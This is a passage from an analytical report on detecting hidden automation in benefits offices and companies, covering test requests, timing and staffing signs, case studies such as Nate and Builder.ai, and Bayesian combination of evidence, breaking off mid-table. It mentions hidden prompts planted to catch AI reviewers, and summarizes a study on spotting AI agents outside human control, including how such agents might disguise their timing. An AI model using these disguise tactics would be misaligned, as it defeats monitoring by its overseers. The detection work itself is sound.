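Asking for consent before each test would usually ruin it. As a compromise, an investigator can ask the organization to agree to occasional unannounced tests. A regulator could make this a condition of a license. The organization might prepare for the tests, but ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people.

Test requests also take staff time. At 15 minutes each, Nevada's baseline for the simplest determinations, 240 applications would take 60 hours, or a week and a half of one referee's work, and people waiting for benefits would wait longer as a result. Three questions sent at night would take almost no staff time, so investigators should start with those and send hundreds of applications only if they already have good reason for suspicion.

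Invented applications to a benefits office raise a more serious problem, because a false claim may be a crime even if the applicant never intends to keep the money. An outsider can avoid this by asking general questions or by working with real claimants who agree to share the office's replies. A regulator may have the power to send invented cases or to let researchers send them.

Tests of private companies often violate the companies' website terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal district court held that researchers would not commit a crime under federal computer-fraud law merely by violating job sites' terms to create fictitious accounts for a study of discrimination. Other countries' laws differ, and the ruling doesn't cover false claims for public money.

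Hidden instructions need particular care when the sender wants a favorable decision. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes a researcher whose paper was rejected by a conference for "scientific misconduct" because it contained a hidden prompt, although the conference's rules had not explicitly banned them. A benefits office might react the same way to a claimant. Anyone who lends a real claim to a test should know this risk, and the instruction should request only a harmless phrase, never a particular ruling.

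The investigator must also decide what to do with the results. ICML rejected the papers of reviewers who broke the rule, which also harmed their co-authors. A study of a benefits office can usually avoid such harm by reporting results for the office as a whole. A referee who signs machine-written rulings may be following a manager's orders, and the public mainly needs to know how the office decides.

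## Ruling out offshoring, templates, shift work and older software

An office that answers a detailed question at 2 a.m. may be using software, or it may have hired people in Manila. Most outward signs of automation have a similar innocent explanation. An investigator can test that explanation by working out what else would be true if it were correct, then checking for it.

### Night work and contractors

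Offshoring and night shifts can keep an office active around the clock, but people still change shifts and take days off. Output should dip at handovers, at weekends and on public holidays in the country where the staff work. Monday morning in Manila is Sunday evening in New York, so Philippine staff who work office hours from Monday to Friday would be active on Sunday nights, New York time, but not on Friday nights. Software would not need to follow that schedule. A domestic night shift should follow domestic holidays, and the office would probably have to advertise the jobs.

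Finding no dip is weaker evidence than finding one, because call centers with foreign customers may stay open on local holidays.

Outsourcing can also make output per listed employee jump, because contractors add to output but aren't on the payroll. The investigator needs to count the contractors, using contracts, the supplier's job advertisements and the online profiles of people who say they work for the supplier. Billed hours are less reliable. At Builder.ai, a British software company that collapsed in 2025, some contractors billed for eight hours after spending less time than that active in the company's programming tool, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

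### Templates, batches and fixed rules

Template letters look alike no matter who sends them. *Manufactured Authenticity* scored descriptions of cryptocurrency tokens for stock phrases, such as openings that begin with "Introducing". The paper cautions that the score measures wording, not authorship, because such phrases can come from human writers, libraries of ready-made text or AI tools.

To allow for templates, an investigator can delete every passage of, say, 15 or more words that appears in several letters and compare what remains. If two 600-word letters share 500 words of standard text, the investigator would compare the other 100, in which the referee explains the case. If these explanations vary from referee to referee as much as they did in old letters, the template explains the uniformity. If different referees still explain unrelated cases in nearly the same way, they probably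 share a drafting tool. Exact repetition is some evidence of a template, since a language model that writes each letter from scratch will usually vary the wording.

Batch release can make careful decisions look instant. If referees spend a week on 60 rulings and a clerk issues them all at 4 p.m. on Friday, the rulings appear within seconds of each other. The investigator should compare the release times with the hearing dates. Cases heard during the week would have waited anywhere from a few hours to four days, whereas software that decided each case on arrival would produce much more even delays. But an office can also run a program once a week, so a batch schedule doesn't show that people made the decisions.

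Fixed rules can produce fast decisions without AI, as Cigna's PxDx apparently does. If an office was already this fast before late 2022, a language model is an unlikely cause. An investigator who can send test requests can check for fixed rules by changing one fact at a time. Suppose a grant has an income limit of $2,000 a month. A fixed rule would approve an applicant with $1,999 and reject one with $2,001 every time, even if the second applicant attached a letter explaining that $100 of it was a refund. A person or a language model that read the letter might decide differently.

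This last check matters mainly for an agreement that restricts AI in particular, since undisclosed decisions by fixed rules are hidden automation too.

### An office that doubled its hours

Suppose a benefits office in New York has 20 referees, who issue 400 rulings a week between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. To clear a backlog, the office signs a contract for "appeals support". Soon the office is active from 8 a.m. to 4 a.m., 20 hours a day instead of 10, and issues another 400 rulings a week at night.

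These signs suggest automation, but offshoring to Manila could also explain them. If the rulings are spread evenly over the working hours, 24-hour entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.94. Output per listed referee doubles, which leaves half of the rulings unexplained. Staff in Manila could produce both changes by working ordinary daytime hours, since 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. there is 6 p.m. to 4 a.m. in New York in winter. The table compares what the two explanations predict with what an investigator might find.

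| | If software decides | If overseas staff decide | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | Night output stays the same on Philippine holidays | Night output falls, unless staff work through the holidays | An average of 20 rulings a night on four such holidays, instead of 80 |
| Weekends | No particular pattern | Activity on Sunday nights but not Friday nights | Activity from Sunday night to Thursday night |
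| Response quality | Good answers to hard questions come almost as fast as answers to easy ones | Hard questions take longer or wait for the day staff | Easy questions take an hour and hard ones a day |
| Staffing | Few new staff | Enough new staff for the extra rulings | The contract pays for 20 reviewers in Manila |
| Wording | Similar explanations under every name | Differences between writers | Differences between writers, but more AI phrasing than by day |

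The holidays provide the best evidence. The office issued only 80 rulings over four nights, when it would normally issue 320 and chance alone would rarely change that by more than about 40. If such a dip would appear in 60% of offices with overseas staff and 2% of automated ones, it is 30 times as likely under offshoring as under automation. The absence of a dip would have been only about 2.5 times as likely under automation as under offshoring (98% ÷ 40%).

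The staffing also fits, because with the contractors included, 40 people issue 800 rulings a week, or 20 each, as before. The AI phrasing is harder to interpret. The reviewers may use a chatbot to polish their English, or a detector may be mislabeling people who write in a second language. Because the reviewers are new, they have no older rulings to compare with these.

Offshoring is therefore the better explanation for the longer hours. This doesn't show that the reviewers make the decisions, because output would drop on the same holidays if software wrote every ruling and someone in Manila had to sign it. But each reviewer issues only four rulings a night, which leaves time for a real review. If the contract had paid for two people instead of 20, they would have had at most 15 minutes for each ruling, and the investigator would have good reason to suspect that software was doing much of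 the work.

### Comparing similar offices before and after

Some confounders, such as a change in the law, leave no distinctive trace of their own. An investigator can allow for them by comparing the office with similar ones over the same period, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*:

estimated effect = change at the suspected office − average change at similar offices

Suppose that before its new contract, the suspected office issued 20% of its rulings within a week of the hearing, and afterward it issued 60% that quickly. At similar offices without such a contract, the share rose from 20% to 30%. The estimated effect of the contract is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Anything that sped up all the offices equally, such as a simpler appeals law, cancels out.

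The method assumes that, without the contract, the suspected office and the comparison offices would have changed by the same amount. This is more plausible if their figures moved together for several years beforehand. Having more comparison offices also makes a coincidence less likely. With only four, the suspected office has a one-in-five chance of showing the largest rise even if its contract did nothing, but with 19 the chance is one in 20.

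The comparison fails when all the offices start using AI at the same time. If the supplier of their shared case-management software adds an AI drafting feature, every office might go from 20% to 60%. The estimated effect would then be zero, even though all of them rely on AI. If only half of the comparison offices started using the feature, their average rise would be 25 points, and the estimate for the suspected office would shrink from 30 points to 15.

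An investigator can sometimes get around this by finding offices that adopted the feature later, or that local law barred from using it. Otherwise the only baseline is the offices' own past, which brings back the problem of changes in the law. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of two changes made at the same time, such as when one contract provides both overseas staff and software.

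### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and credit software with work that people do. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to identify what shoppers take, then charges them after they leave. Shoppers saw no cashier, but they could see that the bill came late. *Amazon Fresh store review* (Downes and Kind, 2021) describes a reporter who received his receipt about 30 minutes after leaving a London branch. *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reports delays of a few minutes to hours.

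According to Retail Insight Network, The Information reported that Amazon's system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, far above the company's target of 20 to 50. People did not necessarily review 70% of sales, because one confusing visit might need several reviews.

Amazon (2024) denied reports that the system relied on human reviewers. It said its staff label shopping data to improve the software and "don’t watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". A company spokesperson quoted by Entrepreneur gave a slightly different account, saying that employees looked into "a small minority" of visits when the technology couldn't determine what a shopper had taken.

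Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that people check a very small percentage of recordings when producing receipts, mostly when the software is unsure, but he would not give the number. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, and said staff had labeled many early visits afterward to train the software. Amazon's statements are consistent with each other if the reviewers watch recordings rather than live video, but its written reply gives the impression that nobody checks receipts.

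Late receipts were weak evidence of who was right, because either human review or slow computing could cause them, and Amazon said it was working on faster receipts. Comparing delays after simple and confusing visits would have been more informative. If Kumar is right, long delays should have mostly followed confusing visits. The reviewers reportedly worked in India, so slower receipts during Indian holidays would have suggested that the system depended heavily on the reviewers.

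Amazon's removal of the system from its American Fresh stores in 2024 is also weak evidence. Retail Insight Network blamed the amount of human labeling, whereas Kumar said shoppers buying a lot want to see a running total. Amazon has since decided to close its Go and Fresh stores but still offers the technology to other companies, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores*.

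### Test purchases at Nate

Nate was a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had entered orders by hand. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) also alleges that Saniger hid the rate from most employees by restricting access to the internal dashboard that displayed it. The law presumes him innocent unless prosecutors prove these accusations.

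Customers and investors saw orders go through, which would have happened whether a program or a person filled in the forms. In a parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2025), America's securities regulator, alleges that Saniger told one investor the automation rate was above 90%. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), investors made test purchases, but Saniger allegedly had engineers standing by to complete them. Placing several hundred orders at an unannounced hour would have been a better test, because a team of people would probably have fallen behind.

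According to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of purchases and led Nate to set up a backup call center in Romania. An outsider who noticed orders slowing down at that time would have had the same kind of evidence that a dip on a national holiday provides.

Sources quoted in 2022 press reports put the manual share of transactions in 2021 at 60–100%, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. Part of the difference from the prosecutors' figure may be due to definitions, because Nate began using simple bots in late 2021, and a person could count these as automation but not as AI. A news report in June 2022 publicly cast doubt on the app's AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and dissolved in January 2023, according to FX News Group's *SEC goes after Nate CEO*.

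### The 700 engineers at Builder.ai

Builder.ai said it used AI to make building apps easy. After its collapse, news outlets reported that its AI was really 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that had repeated the claim, withdrew it in June 2025 after interviewing former employees. They described a working code generator called Natasha, which about 15 engineers had built using GPT and Claude models.

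Builder.ai also employed 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries, but it sold their work as a separate service. As early as 2021, it advertised that a "network of geeks" would help build customers' apps. The reported number of developers was therefore roughly right, but people had connected it to the wrong product. The former employees have an interest in defending their work, though the 2021 advertising supports them on this point.

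The newsletter also argues that a person posing as Natasha would have needed 10 to 30 minutes to reply, so customers would have noticed. It adds that by 2024, developers under pressure to answer faster would have used AI themselves. The argument about delay is persuasive for customers who used the tool live. Someone who watched only the company's April 2024 demonstration video could not have checked the delay, because the video cuts from the request to the finished code, skipping a wait of a few minutes.

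The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. The central allegation against Builder.ai concerned its sales. The Pragmatic Engineer recounts that before the company collapsed, it gave its auditor provisional accounts that cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million. Heal and Smith (2025), in *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai*, reported that investors feared much of its revenue had been artificial.

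## Judging whether the signs survive deliberate disguise

Offshoring or templates can make a human-run office look automated, and an organization that uses automation can try to disguise it as human work. An investigator can judge how far to trust a sign by comparing what it would cost the organization to remove that sign with what the organization saves by letting software decide.

### What each sign costs to remove

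Timing and wording are the easiest signs to alter. The software that writes a letter can also control its wording and when it goes out, and changing either doesn't affect the decision. An organization can also use automatic checks to catch many leftover phrases and invented citations.

Employing people to disguise automation is expensive because the organization has to pay their wages. It could instead lie about its staff numbers, but its budget, payroll and job advertisements would all have to match the false figures.

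To hide fast replies or consistent decisions, an organization has to give up some of what it gained by automating. An office that can answer hard questions in minutes can hold its replies for a day, but claimants then wait longer. That delay is a serious loss if the office automated to clear a backlog, but a small one if it only wanted to cut wages. An office whose software decides identical cases identically could hide that consistency only by deciding some of them wrongly, which would lead to appeals. A petrol station that slowed its pricing software to the pace of a human manager would lose much of the advantage it had paid for.

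Disguise is worth paying for if:

cost of disguise < wages saved − cost of the AI

In the agency example, 1,000 caseworkers decide 20,000 cases a day. Their wages come to $70 million over 250 working days, while the cheapest model would cost $0.7 million. Suppose that disguising the timing and wording of the letters costs another $0.4 million a year. The table shows how much the agency would still save if it kept some caseworkers to make its staffing look normal.

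| Caseworkers kept | Their wages | Cases per caseworker per day | Yearly saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $68.9 million |
| 200 | $14 million | 100 | $54.9 million |
| 800 | $56 million | 25 | $12.9 million |
| 1,000 | $70 million | 20 | −$1.1 million |

With 200 caseworkers, output per employee would be five times the baseline, which is hard to explain innocently. With 800, it would be only 1.25 times the baseline, and slightly easier cases could account for that. A complete disguise would cost the agency more than it saves, but a nearly complete one, with 800 caseworkers, would still save $12.9 million a year. If the agency used the most expensive model with long reasoning, the AI would cost $14.8 million a year, and keeping 800 caseworkers would lose money. Disguise therefore becomes more affordable as AI gets cheaper.

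The inequality leaves out the penalty for getting caught. A 10% yearly chance of a $100 million penalty would cost the agency $10 million a year on average, most of what it saves with 800 caseworkers.

### How experts ranked the signs

Bollinger and colleagues considered disguise when they rated signs of AI activity in their June 2026 study for Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, they listed 12 observable traces and rated how feasible each is to detect and how much it reveals. They gave five traces a high detection value and six a medium one. The remaining trace, continuous activity at a pace no person could sustain, got a low value because it is easy to mimic.

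Three of the experts assessed timing, decision-making and outputs as ways to tell an AI system acting alone from one that a person directs. All three doubted timing. One pointed out that attackers and defenders have long competed over timing, and that attackers began varying theirs once they learned that regularity gave them away. Another thought an agent might not need to disguise its timing, since working through a long task step by step can make it look human. An investigator interviewed separately described an agent that stayed active on a code-hosting site for 56 hours without a break, but expected later agents to limit their activity to office hours.

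The three experts considered output patterns the most reliable sign, especially when a system does far more than its task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. One explained that a human attacker with limited time might disguise a single function in a program, whereas an AI might disguise the whole program.

This finding only partly applies to hidden automation, because the study concerns AI systems outside human control. A manager who wants to conceal automated rulings can tell the model to write two paragraphs instead of ten pages, so excessive thoroughness is about as easy to remove as telltale wording. The quality and speed of the decisions are harder to disguise.

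A benefits office more closely resembles the study's scenario in which staff gradually hand over authority to an AI system. The researchers expect network traffic to reveal little in this case because everything the system does is authorized, so they suggest looking at procurement and budget records instead.

The ratings are informed guesses. The researchers had no confirmed case of an AI system escaping control, so they could not test the ratings on one, and they completed the project in twelve weeks. They acknowledge that three experts is a small sample for the behavioral signs and that a sufficiently advanced system might blend into normal activity.

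### When real employees approve machine decisions

Nominal approval is the hardest case for an outsider to detect. Suppose the agency keeps all 1,000 caseworkers and they approve whatever the model proposes. The staffing, working hours and signatures are genuine. Each caseworker has 24 minutes per case, so the agency passes the capacity test. AI phrasing in the letters would show only that a model drafted them. If the model processes attachments carefully, the agency would also catch a planted conflict between two dates. Its AI spending might be the only outward difference, and an office that used AI only for drafting could spend as much.

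An agency that automated to save wages would have no reason to do this, but its caseworkers might, because approving a draft takes less effort than deciding a case. The disguise costs the agency nothing extra, since it pays their wages anyway, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, present a mathematical model of how this can happen. A worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking the result. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task themselves. The probability of a correct result is:

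(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w and p_a are the probabilities that the worker and the AI get the task right, and φ(s) is the probability that the check catches an AI error. The worker gains from a correct result, loses from a wrong one, and bears the cost of doing and checking the work.

For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in the amount delegated, *d*, so the best choice is to delegate either every task or none. The worker therefore does the tasks by hand, delegates and checks them, or delegates without checking. A small change in the worker's skills or the AI's accuracy can cause an abrupt switch between these options. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the amount delegated, the switch became smoother, but unchecked delegation remained.

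The table uses the values from the researchers' main example. A correct result is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and a wrong one costs them 6 and 12. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The institution bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose also that doing the task by hand costs the worker 2, and that a thorough check costs 1 but catches only a sixth of the AI's errors.

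| | Correct results | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates and checks thoroughly | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The worker does best by not checking, which is the worst outcome for the institution. Even a lighter check would take more effort than it is worth to the worker, who is neither deceiving anyone nor overestimating the AI.

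Better AI can make this worse. Suppose a faster worker is equally poor at catching AI errors, but working by hand reduces this worker's payoff by only 1. The worker gets 3.5 by hand and 3.1 by delegating, so works by hand. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating without checking yields 3.8, so the worker stops deciding cases and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%.

When a worker delegates to a less accurate AI without checking its output, accuracy falls, and an outsider might notice, for example because more appeals succeed. But once the AI is as accurate as the worker, unchecked delegation no longer lowers accuracy, and this sign disappears as well.

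The model has not had a real test. Huang and colleagues fitted it to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI, and they present this as an illustration rather than a validation. The clinician spent about two-thirds as long on each case with AI as without it, but by the model's estimate caught only 9% of the AI's errors. If that is right, even a fairly long review can miss most errors. But the clinician got 15 cases completely right with AI, compared with 14 for the AI alone, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case.

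In the model, more workers check cases when employers pay for visible checking, but the reward the researchers tried, worth 0.2 for a full check, would not be enough to persuade the worker in the table. This approach also works only if the employer can observe real checking. If the employer pays for time spent with a case open, workers may leave cases open longer, which would make nominal approval look even more like real review.

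An agency that orders nominal approval runs a greater risk of exposure than one whose caseworkers have stopped checking on their own, because everyone who signs knows about the order. If each of 1,000 caseworkers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Caseworkers who stopped on their own have no order to report, and may not know that their colleagues have stopped too.

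### When organizations learn the tests

Organizations will learn how investigators look for automation, partly because researchers publish their methods. The ICML organizers warned that reviewers could get around their hidden phrases. Known suspicious patterns are the easiest to avoid, even though an AI security engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that lists of them had worked better than automatic searches for anything unusual.

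Disguise weakens a pass as evidence more than it weakens a flag. Suppose a test flags 80% of automated offices and 10% of human-run ones. A human-run office is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as an automated one (90% ÷ 20%). If half of the automated offices that the test would have caught learn to evade it, its sensitivity falls to 40%. An automated office is still four times as likely to be flagged as a human-run one, but a human-run office is now only 1.5 times as likely to pass as an automated one (90% ÷ 60%), so passing is very weak evidence that an office is run by people.

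Bollinger and colleagues suggest publishing general methods and sharing the detailed patterns only with trusted practitioners. This would slow evasion but make findings harder for others to check. Unannounced test requests are harder to evade even when the method is public, because an office still has to work out which applications are tests.

The main argument that the signs would survive disguise is that an organization would have to hide all of them at once, for years. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that some traces of a complex institution's activity may be effectively impossible to suppress, especially if investigators also have powerful AI. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no evidence for it.

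Time helps the investigator more when disguises slip often and someone outside notices. Suppose an office maintains five disguises, and each has an independent 2% chance of slipping in any month. The chance that all five hold for three years is under 3%. With a monthly chance of 0.1%, that rises to 84%. A rule that software applies to every letter may almost never slip, whereas a false account of who does the work depends on people remembering it.

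The cost of disguise also adds up over the years, but so do the savings from automation. An agency that saves $12.9 million a year after paying for its disguise has no financial reason to stop. Old records are a bigger problem. If the agency automated in 2024 and began disguising its letters in 2026, claimants would still have two years of undisguised letters, and the sudden change in 2026 could look suspicious.

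### Careless, careful and determined organizations

The evidence suggests that outsiders can catch careless organizations. ICML caught 506 reviewers with a method that was already public, and Deloitte and two federal judges published errors that readers could find. But outsiders still miss most careless use, so they can prove individual cases much more easily than they can measure how common it is.

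A moderately careful organization disguises timing and wording but still wants to save money. If it dismisses most of its staff, its high output per employee should give an investigator good reason for suspicion, and test requests may strengthen that suspicion. If it dismisses only a fifth of its staff, it probably has the advantage over the investigator. This judgment rests mostly on reasoning about costs, because few researchers have tested these signs on organizations that were trying to hide their automation.

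An organization determined to hide its automation can keep its staff, run a model on its own machines and tell few people what the model does. The evidence suggests that this disguise will probably hold, at least while insiders keep quiet. Investors who made test purchases at Nate, for example, did not uncover its alleged deception, and public doubts arose after sources spoke to reporters.

An office whose employees have gradually come to approve automated decisions without really reviewing them can be as hard to detect as one that disguises its automation, even though nobody there is hiding anything. An investigator would probably need the office's internal records to detect it.

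## Combining the signs into a finding

An investigator without access to internal records will usually have several weak signs of automation rather than a conclusive one. To combine them, the investigator needs a starting probability and the likelihood ratio of each sign. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can be badly wrong if two signs have the same innocent cause or if nobody has measured how often each sign appears with and without automation.

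### Updating the probability

The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that an organization is automated divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after seeing a sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of benefits offices are automated, so the odds that any one of them is automated are 1 to 9. A sign with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 8. If an office shows this sign, the odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If it also shows a second, independent sign of the same strength, the odds rise to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%.

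A missing sign should lower the probability of automation. An automated office lacks the second sign 20% of the time and a human-run office 90% of the time, so its absence multiplies the odds of automation by 0.22. An office with the first sign but not the second has a 16% chance of being automated. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on catching students who copy answers from AI, similarly argues that an answer that differs from the AI's is informative, especially if the AI was very likely to give a particular answer.

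Investigators who report only the signs they find will exaggerate their case. If they check seven independent signs, each with a 10% false positive rate, a human-run office has a 52% chance of showing at least one.

### When two signs have the same cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are *conditionally independent*, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains in a discussion of AI and false positives in science. This means that among human-run offices, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have the second, and that the same is true among automated offices.

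An offshore contract breaks this rule because it can cause both night activity and high output per listed employee. Suppose 70% of human-run offices with night activity also have high output, mostly because of such contracts, compared with 90% of automated offices with night activity. Among offices with night activity, high output is then only 1.3 times as likely under automation. The table shows what this means for 1,000 offices.

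| | Automated offices | Human-run offices | Share automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Night activity | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Both signs, if independent | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Both signs, if they often have the same cause | 72 | 63 | 53% |

Doctors face the same problem when they repeat a test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used data on patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. If the errors had been independent, the second test would have flagged about a dozen of them again, but it flagged 63. A first positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 9, while a second positive after it had a ratio of only about 1.8. These ratios are rough because only ten of the patients had cancer.

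Two timing measures from the same office are more likely to share an innocent cause than signs from different stages of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, lists the steps by which a country could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting uranium and irradiating it in a reactor, and then tries to detect each step (IAEA, 2014). For a benefits office, the steps might be buying the software, sending it cases and issuing its decisions. Contracting the work offshore could explain decisions issued at night, but it would not explain a software contract priced per ruling.

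### Screening 1,000 organizations

If an investigator accused every office with night activity, 80 of the accusations would be right and 90 would be wrong, and the test would miss 20 automated offices. If only 1% of the offices were automated, 8 accusations would be right and 99 wrong.

A much better test can have the same problem. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, consider a conference that checks 20,000 papers for violations of its AI rules, using a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of the papers break the rules, the detector flags 800 papers that break them and 190 that comply. If only 1% break the rules, it flags 160 papers that break them and 198 that comply.

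An inquiry into one office usually starts from a higher probability, because something prompted it. Suppose a former employee's complaint puts the probability at 50%. The same sign then raises it to 89%. A flag in the screen of 1,000 offices would give the same probability only if the test's false positive rate were about 1.1% instead of 10%, or 0.1% if only 1% of the offices were automated. The investigator must also avoid counting a sign twice. If night activity was the reason for choosing the office, it can't also count as new evidence.

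A second test can make a screen stricter with little extra work. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that if a person must fail both tests to be diagnosed, giving the second test only to people who fail the first is as accurate as giving everyone both. In the screen of 1,000 offices, this would mean 170 second tests instead of 1,000. An investigator could check every office's published budget and send test requests only to the offices that look suspicious. If the two tests were independent, together they would flag 64 automated offices and 9 human-run ones. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, although results may be correlated.

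### Where the numbers would come from

The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) shows what can go wrong with multiplying made-up numbers. Witnesses to a Los Angeles robbery had described a distinctive couple in a partly yellow car. At the trial of a couple who fitted the description, the prosecutor suggested probabilities for six features, assuming, for example, that one car in ten was partly yellow and one man in four had a mustache. He multiplied the six figures and got a chance of one in 12 million that a random couple would have all six features.

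The court overturned the man's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures and had not shown that the features were independent. Men with beards, for example, often have mustaches. The court added that even if the figures were right, there was a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple in the area matched. The same mistake is easy to make in a screen. A pattern found in only one human-run office in 1,000 may look conclusive, but among 900 human-run offices there is a 59% chance that at least one will show it.

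In *People v. Soto* (1999), the court allowed prosecutors to multiply probabilities for DNA evidence because population geneticists generally accepted the method.

As in *Collins*, most signs of hidden automation still have no measured error rates. Researchers have measured some for AI-text classifiers, hidden phrases in peer review and signs of high-frequency trading, but these rates apply to detecting the use of software, not to determining whether a person made the decision. The studies of petrol stations, Amazon sellers and Moltbook accounts had no known cases to check their results against. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar gap in computer security, where the teams that respond to attacks generally don't record whether AI was involved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, but ranks them by an informal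 assessment of their costs and benefits.

Until better figures exist, investigators should calculate with a range. If the sign with 80% sensitivity has a false positive rate between 5% and 30%, it raises a probability of 10% to 64% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one. The base rate is equally uncertain, and the best way to measure it would be to inspect a random sample of offices.

### A study that would measure the error rates

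A regulator with inspection powers could assemble a set of 400 offices and establish from internal records that people make the decisions in 300 and software makes them in 100. The human-run group should include offices that use overseas staff, template letters or AI drafting tools, since outside tests are most likely to wrongly flag these as automated. The automated group should include offices where staff only nominally approve the software's decisions. To identify those offices, the regulator could insert wrong drafts into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

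Analysts would then receive only what an outsider could obtain, such as letters, time stamps, budgets and replies to test requests. They would not know which offices were automated, or how many. For each office, they would record the signs they found and the probability that software makes the decisions. If about 70% of the offices they rated at 70% turned out to be automated, and the same held at other levels, investigators could put some trust in such ratings.

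With 100 automated offices, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The human-run group needs to be larger because a strict screen depends on knowing how rare false positives are. Even if a test flagged none of the 300 human-run offices, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1%.

The researchers should also publish how often each combination of signs occurred. As Fanshawe and colleagues point out for medical tests, separate error rates don't show how far the results depend on each other.

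Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a similar test for peer review. Researchers would produce reviews of the same papers in several ways, from unaided to fully AI-written, with some reviewers trying to avoid detection, and would repeat the exercise as new models came out. Mock benefits offices could likewise decide the same set of old appeals under different arrangements. Researchers would then know who decided each appeal. Mock offices would be best for testing speed, wording and replies to test requests, but staffing and spending would be best tested in real offices, because mock ones have no history of either.

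The real offices may not be typical either. Offices that hide their automation won't volunteer, so any automated offices that do will be ones that automate openly and have no reason to disguise it. The regulator would probably have to choose offices at random and require them to take part.

### What each level of evidence justifies

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on the harm that a mistake would do. Acting is worthwhile if:

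probability of automation > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

The table applies this to three possible actions. The relative harms are illustrative, and a treaty or regulator would have to choose its own.

| Action | Harm of a false alarm, compared with a miss | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Look further from outside | One quarter | 20% |
| Demand an explanation or inspection | Equal | 50% |
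| Declare a breach | 19 times | 95% |

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend fixing the acceptable rate of false accusations before any cases arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a particular suspect. They also suggest a series of responses, from a request for clarification to a penalty, and would never impose a penalty based on a detector's report alone. The same rule should apply to findings of hidden automation. Even if a 95% probability were accurate, one accusation in 20 would be false, and for now the probabilities are based largely on guesses.

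Nuclear inspectors also start with questions. The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* explains that the agency compares what a country declares with what IAEA inspectors find and with other information, including open sources. According to its 2014 report, the IAEA asks for clarification where necessary and may make a special inspection if the country's information is still inadequate. Some countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places to resolve inconsistencies. Inspectors usually have to give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). A suspicious satellite photograph or trade record can therefore lead to a question or a visit long before anyone declares a breach.

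The IAEA needs more than an absence of suspicious signs to clear a country. According to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, the agency must have "sufficiently high confidence" that the country's declarations are correct and complete before it concludes that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Similarly, an office that passes every outside test has not shown that people make its decisions.

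### A file on an imaginary ministry

Suppose a housing ministry promises that an official decides every application for a housing grant. The national ombudsman, who can legally send test applications, investigates whether software decides most grant applications without real human review, either because no official is involved or because an official only formally approves its decisions. The alternative is that officials decide, perhaps using AI to draft their letters.

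The ombudsman starts from a base rate of 10% and gathers five pieces of evidence. All the likelihood ratios are estimates.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Output per listed employee has doubled in a year | 4 | 31% |
| Decisions now go out day and night | 1.3 | 37% |
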